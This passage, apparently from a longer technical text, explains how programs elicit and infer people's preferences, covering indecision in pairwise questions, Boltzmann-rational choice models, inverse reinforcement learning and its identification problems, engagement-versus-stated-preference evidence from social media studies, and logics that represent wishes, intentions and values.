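In the first set of simulations, the artificial people had to choose even when they were indifferent or conflicted. They tossed a coin, followed their most important priority, or favoured the candidate most like themselves. The program estimated the weights using the Bradley–Terry model, which did not describe how they were answering. Its errors in the weights were 14–24% of the largest possible error. Its decisions with those weights were usually still good, losing 0.5–2.6% of the available utility on average, but in the worst individual cases they lost 17–39%.

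The second set tested the effect of letting people report that they can't decide. The figures below are for moderately indecisive people. The error is the sum of the errors in the five weights and can't exceed 2.

| How the program handles indecision | Error after 100 questions | Average utility lost after 25 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Learns from reports of indecision | 0.014 | 0.03% |
| Forces a choice, and people answer exactly as Bradley–Terry predicts | 0.16 | 1.2% |
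| Discards questions that people can't decide | 0.34 | 1.8% |

A report of indecision helps because it shows that the person's weights are near the point where the two options balance. Take someone with weights w and 1 − w who compares an option scoring (0.8, 0.3) with one scoring (0.4, 0.9). The evidence for the first is 0.4w and the evidence for the second is 0.6(1 − w). With the thresholds used above, she is conflicted if

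|0.4w − 0.6(1 − w)| < 0.25 × (0.4w + 0.6(1 − w)),

which puts w between about 0.47 and 0.71. A forced choice only shows which side of 0.6 her weight is on, and if she is guessing, it may show the wrong side.

Separate buttons for "these are equally good" and "I'm torn" barely improved on a single "I can't decide" button. The single button is enough for estimating weights, although having two is still useful for deciding what to do afterwards.

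Real people may gain less from either version. The artificial people reported their indecision accurately, apart from some noise, but real people might press the button to avoid a tiring question. The program also chose its questions to make the most of reported indecision. When the artificial people were indecisive about nearly everything, ideal forced choices did better. The evidence that real people are indecisive is better. Flanigan and Si went back to the transcripts of the 20 kidney interviews and found signs of indecision, such as hedging or going back and forth, in 18 of them.

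### Five checks

A designer can test for most of these problems with a modest number of extra questions.

1. Repeat some questions. Include a few easy ones and a few close ones, change the order of the options, and leave several days between sessions. If the easy answers change, the person is probably not paying attention or has misunderstood the task. If only the close ones change, she may be indifferent, conflicted or still making up her mind. A steady drift in one direction suggests that her view is changing or that she is getting tired, so ask her what changed.

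2. Change the response format. Someone who has chosen between options can later rate or price them one at a time. If the order reverses in a consistent direction, the format is influencing the answers, and averaging the two formats would only hide this. Show her the contradiction and ask which answer she stands by. If she can't say, leave the pair unranked.

3. Allow indecision. Add "equally good" and "I can't decide" to the possible answers, and include one pair in which the first option is better in every way. If she can't decide on that pair, she is probably using the button to save effort. If she can't decide between options that differ a lot, the program should return such choices to her instead of making them.

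4. Test the model on held-out choices, meaning answers that it wasn't fitted to, and compare its accuracy with her own consistency. Suppose she changes 20% of her answers when asked everything twice. Even a perfect model could then predict only 80–89% of her answers. The lower figure applies if she answers some questions completely at random and the rest reliably, and the higher one if she is equally unreliable on all of them. If the model falls well short of this range, it probably has the wrong form or lacks a feature, and the designer should look for thresholds and interactions among its errors.

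5. Show her the resulting rule. Apply it to a realistic batch of cases, summarise who gets what, and put a different rule beside it without saying which one came from her answers. Leila would pass the other four checks, because her answers are stable and a model that always picks North predicts them perfectly. She would object as soon as she saw a timetable with no visits to South. An objection like hers indicates a priority about the whole pattern of decisions. The designer should ask her to put it into words, then have her compare complete rules to find out how much it matters.

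## Inferring preferences from what people do

Long surveys like the one on heart allocation take effort, and some people give up partway. A navigation app can record dozens of choices from one driver in a few weeks without asking her anything. Behaviour can also reveal trade-offs that people find hard to state. Few drivers could say how many extra minutes they would accept to avoid a steep hill, but their routes may show it.

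A program that infers a driver's preferences from her route has to make assumptions about which roads she knew, which of them were open, and how reliably she picks the road she wants.

### The Boltzmann model

Most programs that learn from behaviour assume that people usually choose the better option but sometimes don't. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, the most common version of this assumption is Boltzmann rationality, which takes its name from a distribution in physics. The probability of an act grows with the exponential of β times its expected utility:

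P(act) = e^(β·U(act)) / (the sum of e^(β·U) over all available acts)

The number β measures how reliably the person picks what she wants. Suppose a canteen offers cake, fruit and crackers, which have utilities of 2, 1 and 0 for one customer:

| β | Cake | Fruit | Crackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 3 | 95% | 5% | under 1% |
| −1 | 9% | 24% | 67% |

When β is 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always taking the cake. When β is negative she tends to take what she wants least. For two options, the model is the Bradley–Terry formula with the utility gap multiplied by β.

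Economists arrived at the same formula but explain the variation differently. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that economists assume the customer always takes what she most wants at the time. Her choices look random only because the observer can't see everything that matters to her, such as whether she ate a large breakfast. Computer scientists more often treat the crackers as a mistake. What a program should order for her lunch depends on which explanation is right. If the crackers were a mistake, it should order cake every day, but if she wanted them, it should find out what was different about those days.

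The model predicts poorly when some options are near-duplicates. Suppose the crackers run out, and she takes cake on 73% of days and fruit on 27%. The canteen then puts the same cake on two trays, and a programmer lists them as separate options. The model now predicts that she will take fruit on only 16% of days, although the second tray gives her little reason to eat less fruit. To avoid this, the designer has to merge options that the person regards as the same.

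The model gets much of its information from the times the customer chooses the option she likes less. If she took cake every day, we would know that she liked it better, but not by how much. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) proves something similar about people who are still learning what suits them. If we assume only that such a person's choices become about as good as they could be, we can infer her favourite act in each situation but, in general, nothing more. If we assume Boltzmann rationality, we can estimate the rest of her preferences as well. But a perfect Boltzmann chooser would need to know exactly how good every option is, and someone who is still learning doesn't know that.

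### Inverse reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and finds behaviour that earns a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it:

1. Posit a reward function.
2. Predict how someone with that reward function would behave.
3. Compare the prediction with what the person did.
4. Revise the reward function to reduce the difference, and return to step 2.

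Suppose a commuter can take a toll road for £2 or a free road that takes ten minutes longer, and she pays the toll on 73% of trips. The program measures utility in pounds, sets β to 1, and uses an assumed value for a minute of her time.

| Posited value of a minute | Advantage of the toll road | Predicted share of trips | Compared with 73% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10p | £1 − £2 = −1 | 27% | Much too low |
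| 20p | £2 − £2 = 0 | 50% | Too low |
| 30p | £3 − £2 = 1 | 73% | Matches |

Real journeys have many junctions, and the value of a turn depends mostly on where it leads. The program therefore scores a turn by its immediate reward plus the expected value of the rest of the journey, so it has to solve a planning problem again every time it revises the reward function. This can take a lot of computation.

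Even so, the method works at a very large scale. Rawat and Rust describe a project at Google Maps as the largest published application they know of. Its developers used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%.

A program could predict the commuter's next trip from her past ones without any reward function. Inferring preferences is useful because they may still apply when conditions change. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has taxed new cars so heavily for so long that past data can't show what a lower tax would do. Economists inferred drivers' preferences from how they bought and traded cars under the high tax, then simulated other taxes. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel would leave most citizens better off, raise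 more revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions. Denmark hasn't tried this policy, so these predictions depend on the economists having inferred the right preferences.

### Many preferences fit the same behaviour

Unfortunately, a perfect match between prediction and behaviour doesn't show that the preferences are right. Suppose again that the canteen customer takes cake over fruit on 73% of days. The Boltzmann model fits this whenever β times the utility gap is 1:

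| β | Utility of cake minus utility of fruit | What she is like |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | She prefers cake and is fairly reliable |
| 2 | 0.5 | She prefers cake half as much and is twice as reliable |
| −1 | −1 | She prefers fruit and tends to choose what she wants less |

This is the identification problem. Whether we use a β of 1 or 2 doesn't matter if we apply the same β to all the commuter's choices, because it only changes the scale of her utilities. It matters when we compare her utilities with something on a fixed scale, such as money. Her trips fit a β of 1 if she values a minute at 30p, but also a β of 2 if she values it at 25p. Raising the toll to £3 can show which is right, because she should then pay it on 50% of trips if β is 1, but only 27% if β is 2.

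Changing the toll cannot rule out a β of −1, because reversing both the commuter's wants and the sign of β leaves every prediction the same at any toll. Perhaps she wants to waste as much time and money as she can, but tends to choose the options that waste less.

A program can also mistake a means for an end. Suppose the commuter turns onto Station Road on 73% of trips because it leads to a fast bridge. A program could set the reward for each turn to the natural logarithm of how often she takes it, which is −0.31 for Station Road and −1.31 for the other turn. The gap is 1, so with a β of 1 it predicts 73%. In this model, the value of reaching the junction is

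log(e^(−0.31) + e^(−1.31)) = log(0.73 + 0.27) = log 1 = 0.

If the program does this at every junction, the rest of the journey is always worth 0, and each turn's reward is its whole value. Rawat and Rust point out that this kind of reward function fits any behaviour perfectly. But when the bridge closes, the program will keep recommending Station Road, because it has recorded the turn as something she wants for its own sake.

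The remedy is to observe her under different conditions. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that behaviour in two sufficiently different environments can identify the rewards up to a constant, if the other assumptions hold. For example, if she stops using Station Road once the bridge has closed, she had been using it for the bridge.

If a commuter keeps using the road, she may like it, or she may not have heard about the closure. Economists often deal with this by assuming that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. They can also assume they know what someone wants and infer that person's beliefs. In one study that Rawat and Rust describe, researchers inferred what professional tennis players believe about where to serve by assuming that each server simply wants to win the game. A commuter's beliefs and wants are both less obvious.

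### Why a preference for simplicity isn't enough

The customer with a negative β is one case of a more general problem. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) models a person as a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns her wants into behaviour. The planner includes all her biases and mistakes. For any reward function, some planner would produce exactly the behaviour we see. So even if we knew what she would do in every situation, we couldn't rule out any reward function.

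The obvious response is to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates both the reward function and the planner. They compare a realistic explanation with three absurd ones:

| What she wants | How she plans | What a helper would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | She behaves as she does whatever she wants | No help can benefit her |
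| To do exactly what she does | She always takes the most rewarding act | She never makes a mistake |
| Not to do what she does | She always takes the least rewarding act | Everything she does is a mistake |
| What we would judge that she wants | With her actual biases and limits | She needs help where her biases mislead her |

Every explanation has to generate her behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The absurd explanations add only a few lines to that program, so they are about as short as possible. The realistic explanation is probably longer, because it also has to specify how far each choice falls short of what she wants. Her behaviour doesn't contain this information, and people disagree about it. For example, some regard Allais's pattern as a mistake and others don't. Armstrong and Mindermann present this part of the argument as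 a conjecture, but they prove that we can't use simplicity to distinguish the realistic explanation from its mirror image, which reverses both the wants and the planner.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* observes that in science, it often doesn't matter which of two theories we use if they always make the same predictions. It matters a great deal when we infer preferences, because the realistic explanation and its mirror image predict the same behaviour, but a helper would do opposite things depending on which one it accepted.

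Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that we should assume resource rationality, meaning that people make good use of limited time and thought, and that this may avoid the problem. The assumption rules out the customer with a β of −1. If cake is worth 1 less to her than fruit and she takes it on 73% of days, she loses an average of 0.73 a day compared with always taking fruit. Tossing a coin would lose her only 0.50 a day on average and take almost no thought. The assumption also makes it less plausible that a person wants nothing, since she would then have no reason to put effort into planning a journey.

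The assumption that people make good use of their thinking excludes these explanations. Limits on computation alone would not, because a person who reverses both her wants and her planner does exactly as much computing as before. Armstrong and Mindermann show in an appendix that the problem remains even if we count running time as part of complexity. The reply therefore doesn't refute their theorem, because it relies on the kind of assumption they say a program needs, one about how people pursue their wants that no amount of observation could establish. They point out that people must already share assumptions like this, since people often agree about when someone is being irrational.

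Resource rationality also leaves more ordinary ambiguities unresolved. A customer who keeps taking cake may want it, or may want fruit but find it too much effort to decide afresh every day. As with the tenant who stopped at a good enough flat, we need separate evidence of how much effort the choice takes to tell which is true. Any behaviour would also count as perfect use of a person's mind if she wanted to do exactly what she does, so ruling out that explanation requires a further assumption that people's wants are fairly simple.

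Researchers have modelled several kinds of limits on people's decision-making, and *More Than Irrational* (2025) adds limited memory. A shopper who buys a second carton of milk may have forgotten the first, and a program that accounts for how forgetful she is doesn't have to infer that she wants two.

Evidence about how someone reached a decision can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely hand could beat hers, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. The call fits both explanations, although she wants to win in one and lose in the other. If she studied the cards and ignored Bob, she probably wanted the money.

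### Why the customer takes the cake

In practice, designers are more likely to go wrong because they overlook an everyday cause. Any of the following could lead the canteen customer to take cake on 73% of days:

| Cause | A way to test for it |
|---|---|
| She prefers cake, all things considered | See whether she also chooses it when she orders in advance |
| Habit: the cake counter is on her usual way to the till | Move the counter |
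| Temptation: she means to have fruit until she sees the cake | Let her order in the morning |
| Ignorance: she thinks the fruit comes from a tin | Label it |
| Social pressure: her team likes to share a cake | Look at the days when she eats alone |
| Lack of alternatives: the fruit has usually sold out | Record what was available when she chose |

Recording more lunches under the same conditions won't distinguish between these causes. Each test changes a condition that matters for one cause and not for most of the others, just as the bridge closure distinguished liking Station Road from wanting to cross the river. The last test takes almost no effort, but many logs record only what people chose, not the options they had.

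### Engagement as evidence of preference

Social media platforms rely heavily on records like these. In April 2023, Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a post or lingering on it for at least two minutes. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform that ranks posts this way to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may be hoping somebody will take the bowl away.

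Their model gives each user two decision-makers. "System 2" thinks ahead, and the model treats its preferences as the user's real ones. "System 1" is impulsive. Each item in a feed is worth v on average to system 2 while its interest lasts, and after each item there is a probability q that the interest continues. Time spent on an item would be worth W elsewhere. There is also a probability p that an item appeals to system 1, in which case the user goes straight on to the next one whether or not system 2 has had enough. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's moreishness. If the user visits at all, then on average

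session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − p·W/(1 − p).

In both formulas, the first term covers the items she wants and the second covers the items she watches after she has had enough. Suppose v is 2 and W is 1:

| Feed | Items she wants | Extra items | Session length | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (q = 0.8, p = 0) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interest lasts longer (q = 8/9, p = 0) | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
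| More moreish (q = 0.8, p = 0.8) | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| Even more moreish (q = 0.8, p = 0.85) | 5 | 5.7 | 0, as she stops visiting | 0 |

Both ways of changing the original feed raise the session length to nine items, but one nearly doubles the user's utility and the other removes most of it. A platform that measures only session length can't distinguish between the two changes. If it keeps making the feed more moreish, engagement rises steadily until she suddenly quits. The platform in this model tries to make its users happy, but goes wrong because it treats their behaviour as their preference.

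Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that maximising engagement is nearly harmless if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. Equal value matters because a platform can also lengthen sessions by offering a long series of instructional videos when one short video would do. The model is theoretical and doesn't measure how moreish any real feed is. It also assumes that users can predict how much they will get out of a visit, which may not hold for people who open an app for a minute and stay longer than they planned.

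Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared engagement with what users said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users. For each one they collected the first ten posts that the engagement-based ranking would have shown, and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. Participants saw these posts in random order and said of each whether they wanted to see more like it. They also answered questions about its emotional tone, its politics and how it made them feel. The table shows how the engagement-ranked posts differed from the recent ones, in standard deviations:

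| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Users wanted posts like these (all posts) | +0.06 |
| Users wanted posts like these (political posts only) | −0.18 |
| Authors expressed anger | +0.47 |
| Authors expressed hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Readers felt better about their political opponents | −0.17 |

Twitter's experiments found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement-based ranking. Yet users barely preferred the posts it selected to those in a chronological feed, and they liked its political posts less than the chronological ones. Engagement therefore seems to be weak evidence of what users want in general, and misleading evidence of which political posts they want.

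Milli and colleagues then re-ranked about twenty posts for each user by what she said she wanted. The new top ten were less angry and less partisan than the engagement-ranked posts, mostly because they included fewer posts from the user's political opponents and less hostility towards her own side. Hostility towards her opponents stayed about the same. Ranking by stated preference may therefore give people more of what they already agree with, although a larger pool of posts could include more civil ones from the other side. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the study looked at their feeds at only one point in time.

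Facebook has since built users' statements into a working system. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how the company went beyond likes and watch time in recommending short videos. The company showed randomly timed surveys in the feed that asked, "How well does this video match your interests?" and received thousands of answers a day. Meta found that only 48.3% of the interests its earlier rules identified were real. A model trained on the survey answers raised this to 63.2%, according to Lakhani (2026), in *Meta’s New Reels Algorithm Prioritises “True Interest” Over Engagement*.

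Meta reports that engagement, retention and satisfaction all rose. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, retention is better evidence than session length, because system 2 decides whether to come back. But the survey question doesn't measure regret. The woman who lets the next episode play at eleven at night could truthfully answer that the episode matches her interests perfectly and still wish she had gone to bed.

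### Combining behaviour with statements

Behaviour is better evidence than statements when people know their options, choose often, soon feel the results and aren't acting on impulse. A commuter's choice of road usually meets all these conditions. If she says she loves the scenic route but hasn't taken it once in 200 unhurried trips, she probably cares about scenery less than she thinks. Statements are better evidence when a choice is rare, hurried or tempting, or when the person had few options. Retirement is a rare choice, so what Ruth and Colin say about it is better evidence of their preferences than their past behaviour.

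Observed choices and stated preferences are most useful together when each supplies what the other lacks. Suppose a program assigns equal probability to the canteen customer preferring cake and to her giving in to temptation. If either kind of person would take cake on 73% of days, observing her lunches for a year won't change these probabilities. Then the program asks her in the morning what she would like for lunch, and she says fruit. If 80% of tempted people would say this, but only 20% of those who prefer cake, the probability that she is tempted rises to 80%. Letting her order in the morning would be better still, because she would be making a real choice with no cake in sight.

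Platforms can similarly use a few statements from users to interpret a great deal of behaviour. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users how long they want to spend and comparing this with how long they stay. Suppose a user wants to watch five items and watches nine. If p is the moreishness of the feed, the four extra items imply that p/(1 − p) = 4, so p is 0.8. The platform shouldn't just minimise the extra items, since there would also be none if she never visited, but it can use the estimate to judge how far to trust session length. Meta gives its survey model the company's existing predictions of user behaviour, so that the model can estimate how people who never saw a survey would have answered.

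Designers can also look for users whose statements and behaviour conflict. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) showed young adults a mock feed of eight posts and had them divide a budget of coins among the kinds of content they wanted to see. It counted a gap when someone engaged with low-quality news but gave it at most a tenth of the coins. It then asked these participants to explain the gap, which is more informative than averaging the two measures.

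For some people, a longer conversation may work better than any record of their clicks. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) compared a baseline feed with one built from an interview about what participants wanted. Participants preferred the interview-based feed 48% of the time, but they preferred the baseline 29% of the time and had no preference in the remaining 23%. Another group set up their feeds by hand through a structured procedure, and they preferred the result only 33% of the time and the baseline 28%.

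Behaviour is much weaker evidence of preferences when the program helped to cause it. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a system could show people manipulative advertisements and then conclude from their purchases that they like the products. Feeds can do this more gradually, since people tend to follow accounts that a ranking has already shown them. A designer can limit the problem by recording what the program displayed before each choice and by showing some items at random. If a user watches cookery videos only when the program puts them at the top of her feed, her viewing is probably stronger evidence of the effect of that placement than of an interest in cooking.

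## Representing reasons, intentions and commitments beside preferences

If Martin's sister releases him from his promise to care for their father, a program that has stored only his ranking will still plan for him to retire. To adapt, it needs a record of why he ranks the options as he does and what he has committed to do. Since the 1980s, researchers have designed several ways to store this information. Some store a person's wishes, some store plans or values, and one recent proposal adds the standards that apply to the program's job.

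### Wishes and wants

Planning programs usually take a goal from their user and do not revise it. In *Desires and Defaults* (2010), Thomason points out that people often give up goals while planning. Someone planning a holiday may list all the places she would love to see, find that the trip would cost too much and involve too much travelling, and decide to visit fewer. His logic, first presented in a 2000 conference paper, therefore separates wishes from wants. A wish is an immediate desire, which may be impossible or may conflict with other wishes. A want is a desire that remains once the person has taken her beliefs and other wishes into account.

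The program stores beliefs and wishes as two kinds of rule. For a hiker who has forgotten her rain gear, they might include:

rain → wet (belief)

rain → not wet (wish)

Both rules are defaults, meaning that they apply unless something blocks them. The program uses them to build a consistent set of conclusions, roughly as follows:

1. Start with the facts that aren't in doubt.
2. Add the conclusion of each belief rule whose condition holds.
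3. Add the conclusion of a wish only if the beliefs don't contradict it.
4. If some conclusions can't all be true together, build a separate set for each way of resolving the conflict.

Step 3 rules out wishful thinking. If the hiker believes it will rain, she has to conclude that she will get wet, however much she would like to stay dry.

Wishful thinking can also occur when no belief contradicts the wished-for conclusion. For example, someone who wants decaf coffee and knows that she can have it only if the café stocks it might conclude that the café does. To prevent this, Thomason adds actions and their effects to the logic. The program accepts a set of conclusions only if each one follows from the beliefs and the steps of some plan. Wanting decaf is therefore not enough to conclude that the café has it, but if she already believes it does, she can conclude that ordering a cup will get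 her one.

In his 2016 chapter on practical reasoning, Thomason sets out the hiker's full argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. It will probably rain.
2. Rain will soak her.
3. Once soaked, she can get dry only by abandoning the hike.
4. She would prefer not to spend the day in wet clothes.
5. She would also prefer not to cut the hike short.

Lines 1 to 3 are beliefs, and together they imply that she can't satisfy both of the wishes in lines 4 and 5. Two conclusions are permissible. She may decide that on the whole she would rather go home, or that on the whole she would rather hike on. In the more detailed version of the example, going home means two extra hours of walking, with dry clothes at the end:

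| Plan | Gets into dry clothes | Avoids the extra walk |
|---|---|---|
| Walk home and change | Yes | No |
| Hike on | No | Yes |
| Walk home and stay in wet clothes | No | No |

The logic keeps the first two plans because each satisfies as many of her wishes as her beliefs allow. It drops the third, which gives up one wish without satisfying the other.

The logic doesn't determine whether the hiker should go home or hike on. Thomason suggests making such choices with methods that score each attribute and add up the scores, but he doubts that they would help the hiker. They work best when similar decisions recur and the attributes are easy to measure, and the discomfort of wet socks is not. If the remaining sets differ in the beliefs they contain, scoring is the wrong method. For example, if one forecast predicts rain and another predicts sunshine, the hiker should first decide which to believe,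 because the plan with the higher score may depend on the wrong forecast.

Finding the conflict is useful even if the program can't resolve it. A program using this logic would have stored Aethelred's request to retire at 60 as a wish, along with his wish to keep his salary and the belief that he couldn't have both. It would have found two permissible plans and prompted him to choose between them, instead of recording that he ranked retiring at 60 above retiring at 65.

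Thomason later wrote that he wasn't altogether happy with the theory. The logic can't derive new wishes from old ones, so somebody has to enter every wish by hand. It also uses no probabilities, so the hiker makes the same plans whether she is fairly sure of rain or certain of it. Most importantly, it doesn't explain where wishes come from. Thomason thinks that many originate in the emotions, which are hard to capture in rules. One extra detail can reverse a desire. For example, he finds the idea of a glass of white wine pleasant, but unpleasant if there is a dead fly in it. Wassel and Thomason, in *Towards a formalization of the formation and practicalization of goals*, observe that research on planning programs has paid little attention to how people get from raw desires to reasonable goals.

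### Plans that screen out options

A wish can also conflict with a plan. In another of Thomason's examples, someone would like a nap but intends to catch a plane. She doesn't need to compare the pleasure of the nap with the value of the trip, because she has already decided to travel.

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, designed a system around this role of intentions. Weighing options takes time, and the world may change before the weighing is finished. A person or robot that reconsidered everything at every moment would never get much done. Computer scientists call systems of this type belief–desire–intention systems. This one has four stores: beliefs, desires, a library of recipes for achieving things, and the plans that the agent has actually adopted, which consist of intentions. It works as follows:

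1. One component looks for gaps in the adopted plans and proposes ways to fill them.
2. Another proposes new options when something in the world changes.
3. A filter checks whether each option is compatible with the adopted plans.
4. The system weighs the compatible options against one another and adds the winner to its plans.
5. It weighs an incompatible option only if that option triggers an override, which the designer reserves for serious problems and good opportunities.

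Suppose a lecturer has adopted a plan for the day. She will lecture until noon, attend a meeting from 1.00 to 2.30, buy a book, and collect her daughter from school at 3.30. Her assistant receives four new options:

| New option | Conflict with the plan | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Lunch with a colleague, 12.45–1.45 | Overlaps the meeting | Drops it without weighing it |
| Coffee with a student, 2.45–3.00 | None | Weighs it against other uses of the time |
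| Spending all her cash on lunch at 12.15 | None, since she can buy the book by card | Weighs it |
| Leaving at 1.15 because her daughter is ill at school | Overlaps the meeting | Weighs it anyway, because illness triggers the override |

Someone who plans to attend a meeting might well enjoy a conflicting lunch more. An assistant that compared utilities afresh would have to consider skipping the meeting each time an invitation arrived. Treating the plan as a filter avoids this by ruling out conflicting options before they are weighed. If 30 options come up in a day, 24 of them conflict with the plan, and weighing one takes five minutes, the filter saves two hours.

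The plan is deliberately incomplete. She has decided to buy a book but not how to pay for it. If she later decides to pay in cash, the third option will conflict with the plan and the filter will drop it. The assistant can also use gaps in the plan to work out what to do next. If the bookshop is closed and she intends to read the book today, the assistant should try the library. If it knew only that she ranks the bookshop above the library, it couldn't tell that she needs to visit either.

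The difficult part of the design is deciding what should trigger the override. Bratman and colleagues illustrate this with Rosie, a repair robot that has brought a new picture tube to mend a faulty display:

| What Rosie finds | Does it reconsider? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The contrast control is off | Yes | It turns up the contrast and saves a tube |
| The old tube is repairable, and repair is slightly better than replacement | Yes | It repairs the tube, but deciding cost more than it gained |
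| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Yes | It keeps to the plan and has wasted time |
| There is a spare tube on site, worse than the one it brought | No | It loses nothing |
| The spare is slightly better and easy to compare | No | It misses a small gain |
| The spare is slightly better but slow to compare | No | It comes out ahead, because comparing would have cost more than the gain |

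No override rule gets all six cases right, because Rosie would have to know the result of reconsidering before deciding whether to reconsider. The designer can only choose a rule that works well on average. Suppose reconsidering costs £5 in time. It is worth doing if it saves a £100 tube one time in ten, which averages £10, but not if it saves £2 half the time, which averages £1.

Storing intentions separately also solves a problem with incomplete preferences. Suppose Ines has no preference between freedom at home and security abroad, but has to choose and decides to move. An assistant that stores only preferences must either keep reopening the question or wrongly record that she ranks security above freedom. If it stores her decision as an intention, it can start looking for flats abroad without recording a preference she doesn't have. If the move later falls through, it won't assume that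 she would prefer another rich dictatorship to her own country.

Bratman and colleagues describe a rational agent as "committed" to doing what she plans. Because of this commitment, she works out how to carry out her plans, ignores most conflicting options, assumes that she will do what she intends, and doesn't readily reconsider. Commitment in Sen's sense is different because it doesn't rest on the person's own welfare. The difference affects what a designer should store. The lecturer can cancel her trip to the bookshop whenever she likes, but Martin needs his sister's agreement to cancel his promise. If a program stores the promise as an ordinary intention, it will drop it as soon as he changes his mind, so the record needs another field for who can release him.

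### Arguments labelled with values

A record that someone intends to move abroad doesn't show why. Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *States, Goals and Values*, represent the reason as an argument with a fixed form: in the present circumstances, I should do this action, which will bring about a new situation, achieve this goal and promote this value. Someone who enters a bar on a hot day might order a lager (the action) to quench her thirst (the goal) and so become happier (the value). If the lager has run out, a program that stores all three can offer her water, which would also quench her thirst.

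The program stores possible situations and the actions that lead from one to another. Rules label each change as promoting, demoting or not affecting each value. The labels apply to changes, not situations, because the same situation can be a gain for one person and a loss for another. For example, ending up with £100 promotes wealth only for someone who had less before.

To choose an action, the program builds an argument for each action that would promote a value. It then looks for objections using a list of 17 standard questions, such as whether the circumstances are as described, whether another action would achieve the same goal, and whether the action has a side effect that demotes some other value. It uses the person's ranking of her values to determine which arguments survive the objections.

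Atkinson and Bench-Capon apply this to Mary and Jane, who have each received a job offer in Australia that would make them rich and famous. Each has a partner who would stay in Britain. Suppose both rank their relationship first, happiness second and money third:

| Value | Effect of moving on Jane | Effect of moving on Mary |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship | None, as she would still have a partner | None, as she would still have a partner |
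| Happiness | Promoted, because success makes her happy | Demoted, because separation makes her unhappy |
| Money | Promoted | Promoted |

Jane moves and Mary stays, although they rank their values in the same order. They differ only in their rules about what makes them happy. The program can identify these rules, which gives the women something specific to discuss. Mary might ask whether Jane will really be happy so far from her partner. The rules also cover new options. If Mary's partner found work in Australia too, moving would no longer separate them, and she would move for the extra money.

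Rules can also represent someone who wants enough of a thing and no more. Suppose a man earns £10 an hour for an eight-hour day. He needs £80 a day and beyond that wants as much free time as possible. He will refuse a ninth hour, because more money no longer promotes any value for him. If his employer raises the rate to £16 to tempt him, he will want to work only five hours, because that is now enough to earn £80.

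The main weakness is that a ranking of values doesn't show how much of one is worth how much of another. Since Mary ranks happiness above money, the program will have her refuse the job at any salary. Atkinson and Bench-Capon suggest that the program could instead put avoiding losses ahead of making gains and use the ranking of values only to break ties. This still doesn't specify the salary at which Mary would accept the job. To represent that, the designer needs weights, as in an additive utility function.

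The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List also start from reasons, but they derive a complete set of preferences from them. In their theory, published in 2013, each option has various properties, and only some of these motivate the person at a given time. We can call those her salient reasons. She also has a fixed way of weighing sets of properties against one another. If M is the set of salient reasons and M(x) is the set of those that option x satisfies, then

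x ≽ y if and only if M(x) weighs at least as much as M(y).

Martin's preference can therefore reverse without any change in how he weighs things:

| Salient reasons | Satisfied by hiring a carer | Satisfied by retiring | He prefers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| His comfort, his father's happiness | Both | His father's happiness | Hire a carer |
| His comfort, his father's happiness, his promise | His comfort, his father's happiness | His father's happiness, his promise | Retire |

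Dietrich and List show that, given some technical conditions, preferences have this form if they meet two requirements. The person must be indifferent between options that satisfy the same salient reasons, and a newly salient reason must not change her ranking of two options that both fail to satisfy it. Ten possible reasons can be salient in 1,024 combinations, so one way of weighing them can generate up to 1,024 different rankings. On this theory, we can think of a person's all-things-considered preference as the one she has when everything that matters to her is salient.

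Like resource rationality, this theory can explain almost any behaviour after the event, so it needs separate evidence of which reasons were salient. A program can gather such evidence by reminding Martin of his promise before some choices but not others. If he regularly puts retirement first when reminded and the carer first when not, salience is a good explanation.

### Evaluate, commensurate, decide

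Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a more general model of how people get from values to choices. It has three stages:

1. Evaluate: a separate procedure for each value scores or ranks the options.
2. Commensurate: another procedure combines these results into a single ordering, as far as the person is willing to trade the values off. The trade-offs can depend on the context, and some options may stay unranked.
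3. Decide: a third procedure chooses actions that fit the ordering.

Suppose Ines can take a slow train for £40, which takes three hours, or a fast one for £70, which takes two. On holiday she would pay £20 to save an hour, but on the way to a job interview she would pay £50. The evaluations of price and time are the same on both trips, and only the commensuration differs:

| Choice | Evaluate | Commensurate | Decide |
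|---|---|---|---|
| Train for a holiday | Fast train costs £30 more and saves an hour | An hour is worth £20 | Slow train |
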